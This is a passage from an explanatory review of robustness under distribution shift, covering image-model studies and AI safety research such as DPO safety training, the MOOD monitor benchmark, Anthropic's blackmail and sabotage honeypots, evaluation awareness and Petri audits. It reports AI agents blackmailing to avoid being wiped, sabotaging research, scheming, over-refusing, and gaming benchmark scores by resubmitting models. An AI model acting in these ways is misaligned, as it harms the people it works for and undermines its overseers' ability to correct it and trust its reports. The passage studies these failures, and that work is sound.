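where $\widehat{\text{err}}_d(h)$ is the measured error of rule $h$ in domain $d$. Worst-group training (Group DRO) follows the same idea. It had the lowest average accuracy in the DomainBed preprint, but average accuracy isn't what it tries to maximize.

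Dwork and colleagues prove a guarantee for this approach, on the assumption that the training and test domains are random draws from one population and that some available rule does acceptably well in all of them. With $n$ training domains, the share of new domains in which the chosen rule exceeds the error limit is, with probability $1-\delta$, at most of the order of

$$\frac{k\log^2 n+\log(1/\delta)}{n}$$

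Here $k$ is the size of the largest set of domains that the available rules can divide into good and bad in every possible way. The bound shrinks only as the number of domains grows, not as more images are collected from the same domains. With three training domains, as in PACS, it gives practically no guarantee. Dwork and colleagues also prove a nearly matching lower bound, so no algorithm could do much better in general.

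The assumption about random domains fails in the hospital records. The column was a good predictor even in the worst training region, so concentrating on that region did little to reduce the model's reliance on the column. Group DRO scored 0.317 in the hardest version of the test, barely above ERM's 0.305.

### When pretraining has already covered the test domain

When most networks were pretrained on ImageNet, a model tested on the sketches in PACS had not seen sketches in either pretraining or fine-tuning. CLIP and its successors learn from hundreds of millions of captioned web images, many of which are drawings, so they may have learned to recognize sketches before fine-tuning.

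Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, measured how much this matters. They took a public collection of 200 million captioned web images and labelled 19,000 by hand as natural, renditions (such as sketches, paintings and clip art) or ambiguous. They used classifiers trained on these labels to extract 57 million images that were almost certainly natural and 16 million that were almost certainly renditions. They also removed images of the wrong type from the test sets, then trained CLIP models from scratch on training sets of equal size.

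| Training images (57 million in each case) | Accuracy on natural images (%) | Accuracy on renditions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| Natural images, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| Random sample of the web collection | 37.0 | 39.6 |

CLIP lost more than half of its accuracy on renditions when its training data contained none. The second row is the best evidence that the renditions themselves accounted for the difference, because the random sample also contains many ambiguous images that the first training set lacks. The pattern was stable between 4 and 57 million training images, and Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect it to hold for larger sets.

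An earlier study had removed training images that closely resembled the test images and found that CLIP still did well. But at least 6.4% of the remaining images, roughly 11 million, were renditions. So the study ruled out memorized test images as the explanation, but not familiarity with the style.

Some of CLIP's robustness was real. A CLIP model trained only on natural images kept its effective robustness relative to ImageNet-trained networks on new kinds of photographs, but lost much of it on renditions. Having seen similar images in training may also have contributed to CLIP's high score on the HAC action videos, some of which show cartoon characters.

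Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, studied this problem in methods that fine-tune CLIP-style models. They scored every image in five DomainBed datasets by how closely the pretrained model's features for the image matched its features for a caption naming the correct class. They discarded images with the lowest scores, which often came from wrong labels, and the very highest, which often came from words printed in the picture. They then split the remaining images at a score of 0.21, calling the higher-scoring group "in-pretraining" and the lower-scoring group "out-of-pretraining".

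| Model | In-pretraining (%) | Out-of-pretraining (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model, no fine-tuning | 79.0 | 48.1 |
| ERM | 71.1 | 47.0 |
| CORAL | 70.6 | 45.8 |
| MPA (weight averaging) | 79.8 | 53.0 |
| CLIPood | 84.7 | 57.1 |
| MIRO with MPA | 84.1 | 57.2 |
| Model trained on all domains, including the test domain | 91.0 | 75.8 |

CLIPood, which keeps the fine-tuned model close to the pretrained one, closes 68% of the gap between ERM and the last row on in-pretraining images, but only 35% on the other images. ERM made the pretrained model 7.9 points worse on images it already handled well, and part of CLIPood's lead over ERM comes from avoiding that damage. CORAL did slightly worse than ERM on both groups.

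Teterwak and colleagues somewhat overstate their case when they conclude that current methods mostly exploit pretraining and fail to learn new features that generalize. On the out-of-pretraining images, CLIPood beat the pretrained model without fine-tuning by 9.0 points and ERM by 10.1, so its fine-tuning helped. The lead over ERM may include a tuning advantage, however, because each method used the settings its developers recommended.

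The names of the two groups also imply more than the score measures. An image can score low because the object is small or partly hidden, even if the pretraining data contained thousands like it. The model trained on the test domain also did 15 points worse on the second group, so those images are probably harder for any model. Teterwak and colleagues chose the cutoff of 0.21 because fine-tuned models start to improve sharply around there, so some difference between the groups was inevitable.

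*Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024) proposes reducing leakage by training from scratch or pretraining without labels, and by using several test domains. Pretraining without labels keeps a model from learning the names of the test objects in advance, but it can still expose the model to sketches. Training from scratch avoids this, but it means testing models that few people would use. Mayilvahanan and colleagues were able to filter the pretraining data instead, because it was public. Outside researchers can't do that for most leading language models, whose developers keep the pretraining text private.

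## What do alignment papers mean by robustness under shift?

Alignment papers use "out-of-distribution" for at least six kinds of change, from a fresh batch of similar prompts to a different job for the model. Success under one kind of change is weak evidence of success under the others. Three papers from 2026 report safer or better behaviour on unfamiliar data, but they test different changes and measure success differently. In one, the unfamiliar benchmarks were barely harder than the familiar one.

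### Six kinds of change

The mildest change is a new set of prompts from the same source as the training data. A good result shows that the model did more than memorize its examples, but not how it will respond to other kinds of requests.

A new harm category is a larger shift. In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) trained models on requests about cybercrime and tested them on requests about violence and physical harm. A model that passes such a test may have learned something general about harm, or it may refuse everything. The test must also include harmless requests to distinguish the two.

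A new task format can change a model's behaviour even when the request stays the same. When Gupta and colleagues compared chat with tool use, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-14B refused almost the same share of harmful requests in chat (76% and 75%), but with tools available, 23% of the requests that Llama had refused led to an unsafe tool call, compared with 52% for Qwen. Safety reminders in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) lowered the rate from 25% to 3% for Gemma-3-27B but only from 63% to 39% for Qwen.

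Estimates of this effect vary widely. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that violation rates rose from zero in chat to as high as 85% with tools. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026), which covers models that take images as well as text, reports that failures to refuse rose by an average of only 5.7 percentage points. The two papers count different things as failures, so these figures aren't directly comparable.

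The correct behaviour can also change with the format, because an agent may learn only partway through a task whether it has permission to act. In *AgentBoundary*, Yang, Mi and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5.5 blocked 99.5% of unauthorized actions that looked routine, so it would have scored nearly perfectly on a test that counted only blocked actions. But it completed only 28.7% of authorized tasks that looked risky.

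A new domain is a change of subject or style, such as from Reddit posts to news articles. Grading is harder here because the standard for a good answer may change too. Karouzos and colleagues trained models on answers from an engineering forum and tested them on cooking questions, apparently with little loss in performance. When they changed the LLM judge's instructions to include whether each answer suited a cooking forum, two models trained only on engineering data lost 3 to 4 points. Part of their apparent robustness came from grading that had not accounted for the change of domain.

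Hostile inputs are different because an attacker is searching for prompts that make the model fail, so the failure rate depends on the attacker's skill and effort as well as on the model. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (Kumar, Smith and Yadav, 2026) reports that its method cut the average success rate of five attack methods from 37.4% to 20.9%. This is evidence of better resistance to those attacks at the effort tested. A more determined attacker might succeed more often, and the figures don't estimate how often the model fails for ordinary users.

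Later fine-tuning changes the model rather than its inputs. Kumar and colleagues cite Qi and colleagues, who found that even modest fine-tuning can compromise safety. A model could therefore refuse every harmful request in a developer's tests and stop refusing after a customer fine-tunes it. None of the three papers below tests for this.

### Three papers from 2026

All three papers train on preference data, which consist of pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a label for the better one. The standard baseline is direct preference optimization (DPO), which minimizes the average over all pairs of

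$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

The prompt is $x$, the preferred response is $y^+$ and the rejected one is $y^-$. The model being trained assigns a response the probability $\pi_\theta$, and a fixed earlier copy assigns it $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ scales the comparison. The loss falls as the model shifts probability from the rejected response to the preferred one.

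Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control*, look for a model whose safety loss stays low when its weights change slightly. Their method, ShaPO, minimizes

$$\max_{\lVert\epsilon_S\rVert\le\rho} L(\theta+\epsilon_S)$$

where $L$ is the loss, $\theta$ the model's weights and $\epsilon_S$ a change of size at most $\rho$. The change affects only $S$, the 1% of neurons that best match the difference between safe and unsafe responses inside the model. At every fifth training step, the program shifts these neurons in the direction that raises the loss fastest, works out an update from there, and applies it to the original weights. One version of ShaPO also uses a separate model that scores how harmful a response is.

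Kumar and colleagues reorder the training examples. A pair of safe and unsafe responses counts as easy if the model's own answer before training resembles the safe one more than the unsafe one. Training runs in three stages of increasing difficulty, and each stage starts with its easiest pairs and gradually adds harder ones. After each stage, the newly trained model becomes the reference $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

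Karouzos and colleagues compare existing training methods. In their most successful approach, a larger model writes responses to prompts from the target domain, and a smaller model learns from those responses. Because the training data include target-domain prompts, this is domain adaptation rather than domain generalization.

The table describes the safety experiments in each paper.

| | Yang, Tao and colleagues | Kumar and colleagues | Karouzos and colleagues |
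|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, a set of safety preferences | About 7,400 filtered pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF and HH-RLHF | Cybercrime pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, violence prompts, or both |
| Shift | Four other safety benchmarks | Three other safety benchmarks, plus hostile inputs | From cybercrime to violence and physical harm |
| Baselines | Supervised fine-tuning, DPO and four DPO variants | DPO and three other ways of ordering the data | Untrained model, supervised fine-tuning and five preference methods |
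| Tuning of baselines | Common settings, no search reported | Shared settings, no search reported | Fixed settings, no search reported |
| Selection rule | None reported for checkpoints | Validation pairs, for the number of stages only | Final checkpoint |
| Seeds | Not reported | Three | Fixed, with no repeat runs reported |
| Size of gain | Unsafe responses from Llama-3-8B: 22.9% with DPO, 0.7% with ShaPO | Harmful responses, averaged over three models: 23.5% with DPO, 9.9% with the new method | Safe responses from Llama-3.1-8B after reinforcement learning: 39.5% with source data, 95.6% with synthetic target data |
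| Also not reported | Error bars, a measure of the shift, refusals of harmless requests | Harmful response rate on familiar prompts | Error bars, a measure of the shift, refusals of harmless requests |

Most of ShaPO's 22-point gain over DPO is not a gain in robustness to shift. DPO's rate of unsafe responses, according to one of the two LLM judges, was 26.6% on prompts from the training source and 28.8% on the four other benchmarks. For Dr.DPO, a variant designed to tolerate unreliable labels, the rates were 4.4% and 3.7%. The other benchmarks were hardly more difficult than the familiar prompts, and methods that did well on one did well on the other, as image models do on datasets that show accuracy on the line. Dr.DPO alone had already cut the unsafe response rate, averaged over both judges, to 2.1%.

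A smaller experiment in the same paper is better evidence. When Yang, Tao and colleagues added only the control of selected neurons to plain DPO, unsafe responses on the four benchmarks fell from 28.8% to 26.3% according to one judge and from 16.9% to 14.1% according to the other. On familiar prompts, the rate rose slightly according to one judge and fell slightly according to the other. A method that specifically helps with shift should produce this pattern, but the gain is under 3 points and the paper gives no error bars. Controlling all the neurons instead of the selected 1% did nearly as well (26.8% and 15.1%).

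Yang, Tao and colleagues justify the 1% by its large share of the worst-case loss. They also tested other percentages on the same four benchmarks, where 1% did best. If those scores influenced the choice, this was a mild form of oracle selection.

Kumar and colleagues have stronger evidence of a gain, because their method had the lowest harmful response rate in all nine combinations of model and benchmark, averaged over three seeds. The gain was about 8 points on two of the models and 25 on the third. It averaged 13.6 points, and the strongest of the simpler curricula achieved 9.7, so the full method adds about 4 points.

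The experiments started from models whose built-in refusals had been deliberately disabled. On the original versions, DPO's harmful response rate was never above 6.7%, and the largest improvement was 2.9 points, so the result is mainly about teaching safety to a model that lacks it. In one case, the training data also mattered more than the method. With a larger but noisier dataset, DPO's average harmful response rate on Llama-3-8B was 72.2%, compared with 22.2% in the main experiment.

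Kumar and colleagues also use different measures for familiar and unfamiliar prompts. On familiar prompts, they check how often the model gives the safe response a higher probability than the unsafe one, and their method improves this by only 1 to 3 points over DPO. On unfamiliar prompts, they count the harmful responses the model writes. Without that count for familiar prompts, we can't tell how much of the 13.6-point gain is specific to the shift.

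Karouzos and colleagues define robustness as a small gap between the source and target scores, but this definition can also mislead. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B to summarize Reddit posts and tested it on news articles, DPO had a gap of 31.8 points and GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method, had a gap of 3.8. They conclude that DPO over-specializes and GRPO prevents this. But on news articles, the judge preferred the two models' summaries to the human reference about equally often (58.1% for DPO and 58.8% for GRPO). DPO's gap is larger because it scored 89.9% on Reddit posts, while GRPO scored 62.6%. The untrained model already had a gap of 29.0 points, and DPO raised its score nearly as much on news (42.1 points) as on Reddit posts (44.9 points).

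Their claim that refusing cybercrime requests does not transfer to violence is also doubtful. After supervised fine-tuning on cybercrime data, only 39% to 42% of responses to violence prompts were safe. But Llama's score on cybercrime prompts was just 4.2 points higher, so it had barely learned the behaviour. The training data may be the reason. Kumar and colleagues used an LLM judge to check PKU-SafeRLHF, and it classified 82.2% of the preferred responses as unsafe, because annotators had marked the safer of two responses and both could be harmful.

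Models given the synthetic data transferred much better. Llama models that learned only from the larger model's responses to violence prompts gave safe responses to over 99% of cybercrime prompts with every method but one. Cybercrime was the unseen category for these models, although the paper calls it the source. But some of these safe responses could be indiscriminate refusals, since the models weren't tested on harmless requests.

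### How to measure a shift

Kumar and colleagues are the only ones of the three groups who measured how much their test prompts differ from their training prompts. They converted each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then trained a simple classifier to tell training prompts from benchmark prompts. They scored the classifier on prompts that it had not learned from, using AUC (area under the curve), the measure called AUROC in the hospital comparison. If $s(x)$ is the classifier's score for how much a prompt looks like a benchmark prompt, then

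$$\text{AUC}=P\big(s(x_{\text{test}})>s(x_{\text{train}})\big)$$

for a random prompt from each set, with ties counting as half. Suppose three benchmark prompts score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two training prompts score 0.5 and 0.2. The benchmark prompt has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is about 0.83. An AUC of 1 means that the classifier separates the two sets perfectly.

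The AUC was 0.998 for AdvBench, 0.978 for SorryBench and 0.964 for HEx-PHI. As a check, Kumar and colleagues tried to separate two halves of the training data and got an AUC of 0.503, about the same as guessing. The benchmarks clearly differ from the training set in some way.

But prompts can be easy to tell apart even when they call for the same behaviour. If every training prompt were a question and every benchmark prompt a command, a classifier could reach an AUC of 1 from the wording alone, even though the right response to a harmful request would be the same. AdvBench had the highest AUC of the three benchmarks, yet the DPO-trained versions of Llama and Yi-1.5-9B gave the fewest harmful responses on it. A low AUC doesn't rule out an important shift either, because a classifier that reads only the user's message can't detect that the model now has access to tools.

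Comparing the prompts' subjects is more informative. An LLM sorted the prompts into harm categories. The categories that each made up less than 5% of the training prompts together accounted for 14% of the training prompts and 39% of the benchmark prompts. Malware and cyberattacks, for example, made up 2.1% of the training prompts and 11.8% of the benchmark prompts. These categories were all present in training, though rare, and most of the benchmark prompts came from categories that were common in training.

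| Harm categories | DPO, harmful responses (%) | New method (%) | Reduction (points) | Relative reduction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare in training | 29.7 | 7.5 | 22.2 | 75 |
| Common in training | 16.5 | 4.4 | 12.1 | 73 |

Kumar and colleagues emphasize that the gain in points is nearly twice as large for the rare categories. But DPO left more harmful responses to remove in those categories, and the relative gain is almost the same for rare and common ones. The method seems to help about equally with rare and common harms, which is useful but isn't a special advantage under shift.

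### MOOD: a test with known training data

If a developer has already safety-trained a model, even a careful comparison with the fine-tuning set can't show that a failure is new to the model. Disabling a model's refusals, as was done to the models Kumar and colleagues used, probably doesn't erase what the model learned about recognizing harmful requests.

Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* by controlling the safety training. Their benchmark, MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), tests monitors, which are programs that read a model's conversations and flag unsafe ones. Existing monitors are trained on large safety datasets, so outsiders can't easily find failures that this data doesn't cover, and developers could add any they did find to the next monitor's training data. MOOD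 therefore provides a restricted training set, and researchers must build their monitors using only that set and a pretrained model.

The set contains 85,164 conversations labelled safe or unsafe. Feng and colleagues took the prompts from HH-RLHF, had an LLM write responses with different levels of harmful intent, and used a second LLM to judge how harmful each was. Another 533,620 examples cover general instruction-following. Feng and colleagues left out seven types of failure to use as test sets.

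Four of these have unfamiliar prompts. They cover prompts designed to get around safety training, false claims that a missing or failed tool worked, hidden tool calls and insecure code. The other three pair familiar kinds of prompts with unfamiliar responses, in which the assistant schemes against the user, flatters the user extravagantly or tries to control the user's actions. A monitor that checks only for unfamiliar prompts could miss these three.

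Feng and colleagues then checked whether the defining feature of each test set also appeared in the training data. They described the feature to an LLM judge and had it search samples of the training and test data. The judge found extreme flattery in 0.3% of the labelled training conversations and 100% of the test conversations. The separation was weakest for controlling behaviour, at 7.8% and 92.8%. Feng and colleagues attribute most of the matches in the training data to errors by the judge. They also found that the training and test conversations overlapped in length and reading difficulty, so a monitor can't succeed just by flagging long or complicated text.

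A monitor gives each conversation a score $S(x)$ and flags it if the score is above a threshold $t$. MOOD sets the threshold using only safe conversations from the training source, so that

$$P\big(S(x)>t\mid x\text{ safe and familiar}\big)=0.01$$

The result for each test set is the share of its unsafe conversations that score above $t$. No unfamiliar conversation influences the threshold, so the benchmark rules out this form of oracle selection.

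An eighth test set contains 500 safe conversations translated into Swahili. A good monitor should not flag them, even though the language is new. Without this set, a monitor could score well by flagging anything unusual.

The test failures are new only relative to the safety training. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the pretrained models may have read about flattery, insecure code or scheming AI systems. They argue that models learn which behaviour counts as unsafe mainly from later training, so excluding the failures at that stage still simulates an unforeseen failure. MOOD also measures only whether a monitor recognizes bad behaviour in a finished conversation, not whether a model's own safety behaviour holds up in an unfamiliar situation.

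## Does safety training that lowers one test score carry over to other tests?

Training can greatly improve a language model's score on one safety test without making it safer elsewhere. Two Anthropic studies from 2026 report examples of this, along with some gains that did carry over. In the first, training on scenarios like those in a test nearly eliminated the bad behaviour on that test but didn't help in broader audits, while training on a different kind of conversation helped with both. In the second, AI agents searched for training methods. The improvements carried over to new tests when the agents had to improve several benchmarks at once, but not when they optimized only one.

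### Training against the test

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues tested models with honeypots, fictional situations in which a model has a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. In the blackmail scenario, an agent learns from a company's email that the employee who is about to wipe the agent is having an affair. The other two honeypots offer a chance to sabotage research or to frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4's misalignment rate averaged 22% across the three.

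Kutasov and colleagues first trained on scenarios much like those in the test. They had Claude write tens of thousands of them, collected responses, and used an LLM judge to keep about 10,000 in which the assistant resisted the temptation. Training on these examples lowered the misalignment rate only to 15%.

They then generated responses with added instructions, such as to admit uncertainty and work openly within established rules, and removed these instructions before training. They again kept only responses that resisted the temptation, so the assistant acted correctly in both datasets, but in the second it explained its ethical reasons more often. Training on the best version of this data cut the rate to about 3%. Dataset size doesn't seem to explain the difference, because results were similar when they repeated some of the comparisons with exactly 8,000 conversations per dataset.

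In the most efficient dataset, the user faces the dilemma instead of the AI. In one example, a security engineer for a power grid asks what automated defences should be allowed to do without human approval. The assistant discusses the trade-offs but leaves the decision to the people responsible for the grid. The table gives training data in tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads.

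| Data added to Claude Sonnet 4's training | Tokens (millions) | Misalignment rate on the honeypots (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22 |
| Scenarios like the test, right action | 30 | 15 |
| Scenarios like the test, right action with reasons | 30 | about 3 |
| The same, with more data | 85 | about 1 |
| Advice on users' dilemmas | 3 | about 1 |

Kutasov and colleagues also ran automated audits, in which one language model stages many kinds of situations for the tested model and another grades its behaviour. Training on scenarios like the test did not reduce misalignment in these audits. The model trained on advice scored best overall among those compared, with about 1/28 as much data as the largest honeypot dataset. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training against the test is risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it.

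### Why the advice may have worked better

Kutasov and colleagues argue that the advice data is more likely to help in new situations because it is so different from the test. But the advice data also had better answers. Claude wrote a dilemma and a first answer, then rewrote the answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes the values and character Anthropic wants Claude to have. Without the rewriting, the misalignment rate was 19%, worse than the 15% from the simplest honeypot data.

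The change of format alone therefore did little for the honeypot score. Kutasov and colleagues don't report rewriting the honeypot responses in the same way, so we can't tell whether the audit gain came from the unfamiliar format, the better answers or both. Rewriting them and repeating the audit would help settle this.

Training on documents about the constitution and fictional stories about well-behaved AIs also helped, although the stories weren't specifically about blackmail. In one experiment, this training cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The advantage persisted when Kutasov and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to make the models more harmless. In their first experiment with stories, the comparison model didn't train on any, so it trained on less text overall. A model trained on the same amount of unrelated fiction would be a better baseline. Kutasov and colleagues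 say they don't know which features of the stories matter, and that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might be enough.

A smaller change, adding tools and more varied system prompts to ordinary chat training, made the model's honeypot scores improve faster, even though the model never needed the tools and the users' requests stayed the same. Kutasov and colleagues call this effect substantial in their introduction and "small but significant" in their results, and the second description seems safer.

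### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and later models

Anthropic trained only two of its released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on the scenarios resembling the honeypots. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate fell to nearly zero. But Kutasov and colleagues report that, in situations unlike those in this training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or either Claude 4.6 model, which had the newer kinds of training.

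This fits the experiments, but it can't isolate the cause, because Anthropic also improved other training data, the reinforcement-learning tasks and the rewards. Sonnet 4.5 also did well by the standards of its time. When Anthropic audited 14 leading models in 2025, it had the lowest overall score for misaligned behaviour, slightly below GPT-5's.

Some of these good scores may reflect evaluation awareness. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* reports that the model mentioned being tested more often as training progressed, and that models that mention this rarely take harmful actions. Transformer's news article *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that when researchers suppressed the internal signals associated with recognizing a test, misbehaviour increased in some cases, but Sonnet 4.5 remained at least as aligned as earlier Claude models.

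Anthropic did not publish full honeypot results for Haiku 4.5 because the model so often recognized the scenarios. In a system card passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Anthropic wrote that it did not trust the tests to represent behaviour in real situations of this kind. However, the shorter version of *Teaching Claude Why*, by Kutasov and colleagues, cites perfect scores on the same type of test since Haiku 4.5 as a sign of progress. Those scores are weak evidence unless the later models were less likely to recognize the test.

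The training experiments are partly protected against this problem because their models finished pretraining before Anthropic published the honeypots, so the models couldn't have read about them. The models could still have noticed that the situations were artificial. Training on thousands of artificial dilemmas might even teach a model to spot such situations, which would lower the honeypot score without changing the model's behaviour elsewhere.

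### How Petri audits a model

The second study uses Petri, an open-source auditing tool that Anthropic released in 2025. A researcher writes a short seed instruction describing a behaviour or situation to test. An auditor model plans a scenario and talks to the target model over several turns, playing the user and inventing tools and their results. It can also return to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else. A judge model then scores the transcript for traits such as deception or sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery).

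Petri can cover far more situations than three honeypots, but its scores depend on which seeds the researcher includes. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) warns that the scores are mainly useful for comparing models, since the absolute values depend on how many seeds could plausibly bring out the behaviour. That release expanded the original 111 seeds to 181 and made the scenarios more realistic, which reduced stated awareness of being tested by a median of 47% in Claude models. The rate of misaligned behaviour stayed broadly similar for most models, but several took less unrequested initiative, probably in part because the temptations had become too subtle for them to notice.

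Anthropic has since handed Petri to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, partly so that other organizations will see the tool's results as neutral. Anthropic has used Petri in the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5.

### Automated researchers and ten alignment failures

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to search for better safety training for ten alignment failures. These were sycophancy, jailbreaks (harmful requests disguised to get past a model's safeguards), prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in the data a model reads), power seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violations, reward hacking and concealing uncertainty. For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on a model with 2 to 7 billion parameters. They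 read earlier research, proposed training methods, and revised them after seeing the scores. Each method had about 30 minutes on one GPU, and the agents could not train on benchmark data or on responses from a stronger model.

The agents optimized three to five benchmarks per failure. For each benchmark $b$, Chen and colleagues measured the share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score that the trained model closed, and they combined these shares into a geometric mean:

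$$c_b=\frac{\text{score}_b-\text{baseline}_b}{1-\text{baseline}_b},\qquad S=\left(\prod_{b=1}^{k}c_b\right)^{1/k}$$

Here $k$ is the number of benchmarks. If the untrained model scores 0.6 on a benchmark and the trained one scores 0.7, the method has closed 25% of the gap to a score of 1. A method that closes 60%, 30% and 5% of the gaps on three benchmarks has an ordinary average of 32% but a geometric mean of 21%. If any benchmark fails to improve, the overall score is zero. The agents therefore couldn't succeed by making a large improvement on one benchmark and ignoring the rest.

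For each failure, Chen and colleagues kept one further benchmark hidden from the agents. Some of these benchmarks involved larger shifts than others. For prompt injection, the model had to work as an agent with tools, while for power seeking it played unfamiliar games from a benchmark the agents had already optimized for.

For all ten failures, the method with the highest $S$ beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark. Chen and colleagues had not used the held-out scores to choose these methods, so this is a fair test of whether the gains carried over. For further tests, they picked the leading method with the best held-out score. This made the held-out benchmark a validation set, so the chosen method's score on it could be partly luck. Petri served as the test because no method had been chosen by its Petri score.

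The chosen methods made the models safer in Petri tests for almost every failure and conversation length. They also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Part of the evidence for the larger models comes from the held-out benchmark that had helped to choose the method, but their Petri results support the same conclusion.

For two failures, Chen and colleagues also audited methods from different parts of the ranking by $S$. The table gives the methods' Petri scores, from 1 (safest) to 10.

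| Method | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom of the ranking | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Best on the benchmarks | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Going from the middle of the ranking to the top brought almost no further improvement. Chen and colleagues suggest that there may have been nothing more to learn from the benchmarks, that such small models may have reached their limit, or that the gains may have continued too slowly to detect with four methods per failure. Luck may also have contributed because, as they acknowledge, the best of roughly 150 noisy scores is biased upwards.

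### What happened with only one benchmark

When Chen and colleagues had the agents optimize for a single prompt-injection benchmark, the best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. It closed 2.0% of the gap on one related benchmark and −11.9% on another, where training made the model worse.

Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment on jailbreaks with three teams of eight agents, each team optimizing for a different benchmark. The median agent's best method closed 69%, 24% and 79% of the gap on the three teams' own benchmarks. They then tested each team's winning method on three benchmarks that the team had not optimized for. The average change was within 0.03 of zero for every team, on a scale from 0 to 1.

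The agents never saw the test examples, so memorization can't explain these failures. They had only the benchmark's name, a description and their scores, but repeatedly selecting methods by score was enough to favour those that suited one benchmark. Methods could score well by refusing more requests. On one jailbreak benchmark, methods that failed a check for excessive refusals closed 95% of the gap, compared with 43% for those that passed.

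Some agents tried to exploit noise in the scores. A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods for cheating, and in 26 of these cases an agent had resubmitted the same model, hoping for a better score. One wrote that this was "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In another ten cases, the training data copied a benchmark's format. Chen and colleagues excluded the flagged methods, only one of which, a lucky rerun of an already good method, had reached the top three for its failure. The monitor may have missed other cheating.

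### The two weak baselines

The formula for $S$ compares each method with the untrained model, so a positive score means that training helped, but ordinary safety fine-tuning might have helped just as much. A smaller experiment on sycophancy is more informative because Chen and colleagues reran the search allowing only some kinds of training, and tried at least 150 methods each time.

| Training the agents could use | Best share of the gap closed (%) |
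|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on public data | 6.0 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on any permitted data | 4.5 |
| The same, plus matching the output probabilities of a frozen copy | 18.7 |
| Anything permitted in the main study | 26.4 |

The unrestricted agents beat the agents restricted to plain fine-tuning by about 20 points, even though both searched widely. That is better evidence for the methods than a comparison with an untrained model. But each figure comes from a single search. Chen and colleagues also tested these models only on the optimized benchmarks, so we don't know whether the extra gain carried over to other tests.

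Along with these gains, instruction-following got worse for all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Each method had to pass tests of general knowledge, mathematics and instruction-following, but these generally missed drops of up to about 11 to 13 points. In a blog version, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen and colleagues write that the reported method "preserves general capability". The paper's "largely preserves" is closer to the evidence, but still generous.

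Chen and colleagues also compared the agents with human researchers. They collected 30 ideas for fixing seven of the ten failures from 28 researchers with at least a year of experience in technical AI safety. The researchers had up to eight hours per idea. On all seven failures, the agents' best method closed more of the gap than the best human idea, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to surpass that idea.

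The setup heavily favored the agents, which learned from about 150 results per failure, while the researchers never saw a score and couldn't revise their ideas. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero. A round or two of feedback might have fixed some of the failed ideas. Chen and colleagues say they don't treat this as a direct comparison between the researchers and the agents.

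In a fairer comparison, they started 30 searches from human ideas and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. The two groups reached similar scores. This suggests that the agents' earlier lead came mostly from testing and revising many methods, though it doesn't prove that the ideas were equally good, because the agents could abandon a human idea that wasn't working. For deception, the best human idea and the agents' best method both relied on training the model to give its own honest answer under pressure.

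### When the audit becomes the target

In larger experiments, Chen and colleagues had the agents optimize Petri audit scores directly. Twelve agents worked for a week on a model with 32 billion parameters, and another twelve on one with 72 billion, trying to reduce ten kinds of harmful behaviour at once. The average Petri score fell from 6.20 to 4.92 on the smaller model and from 6.54 to 4.30 on the larger one. Because the agents were optimizing for Petri, these results don't show that the improvement would carry over to another test.

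Without further checks, the agents would have produced models that refused too much. On the smaller model, the top submission scored 48.0 on a combined measure of the ten behaviours, but Chen and colleagues rejected it because it refused harmless requests more often than the untrained model did. The best submission that passed every check scored 21.6.

In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After training on about 2,400 examples, the early version reached a Petri alignment score of 65%, close to the released model's 72%. But 65% was the best result from more than 50 attempts scored with Petri, so some of that score may be due to luck or a close fit to this audit.

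### What the two studies have in common

Both studies found that improving results on one narrow test did little for results on others. Kutasov and colleagues trained on examples very similar to the test, while the agents in the single-benchmark experiments had no access to the test examples and only used the scores to choose between methods. Keeping test data out of the training set is therefore not enough to make a safety gain carry over to other tests.

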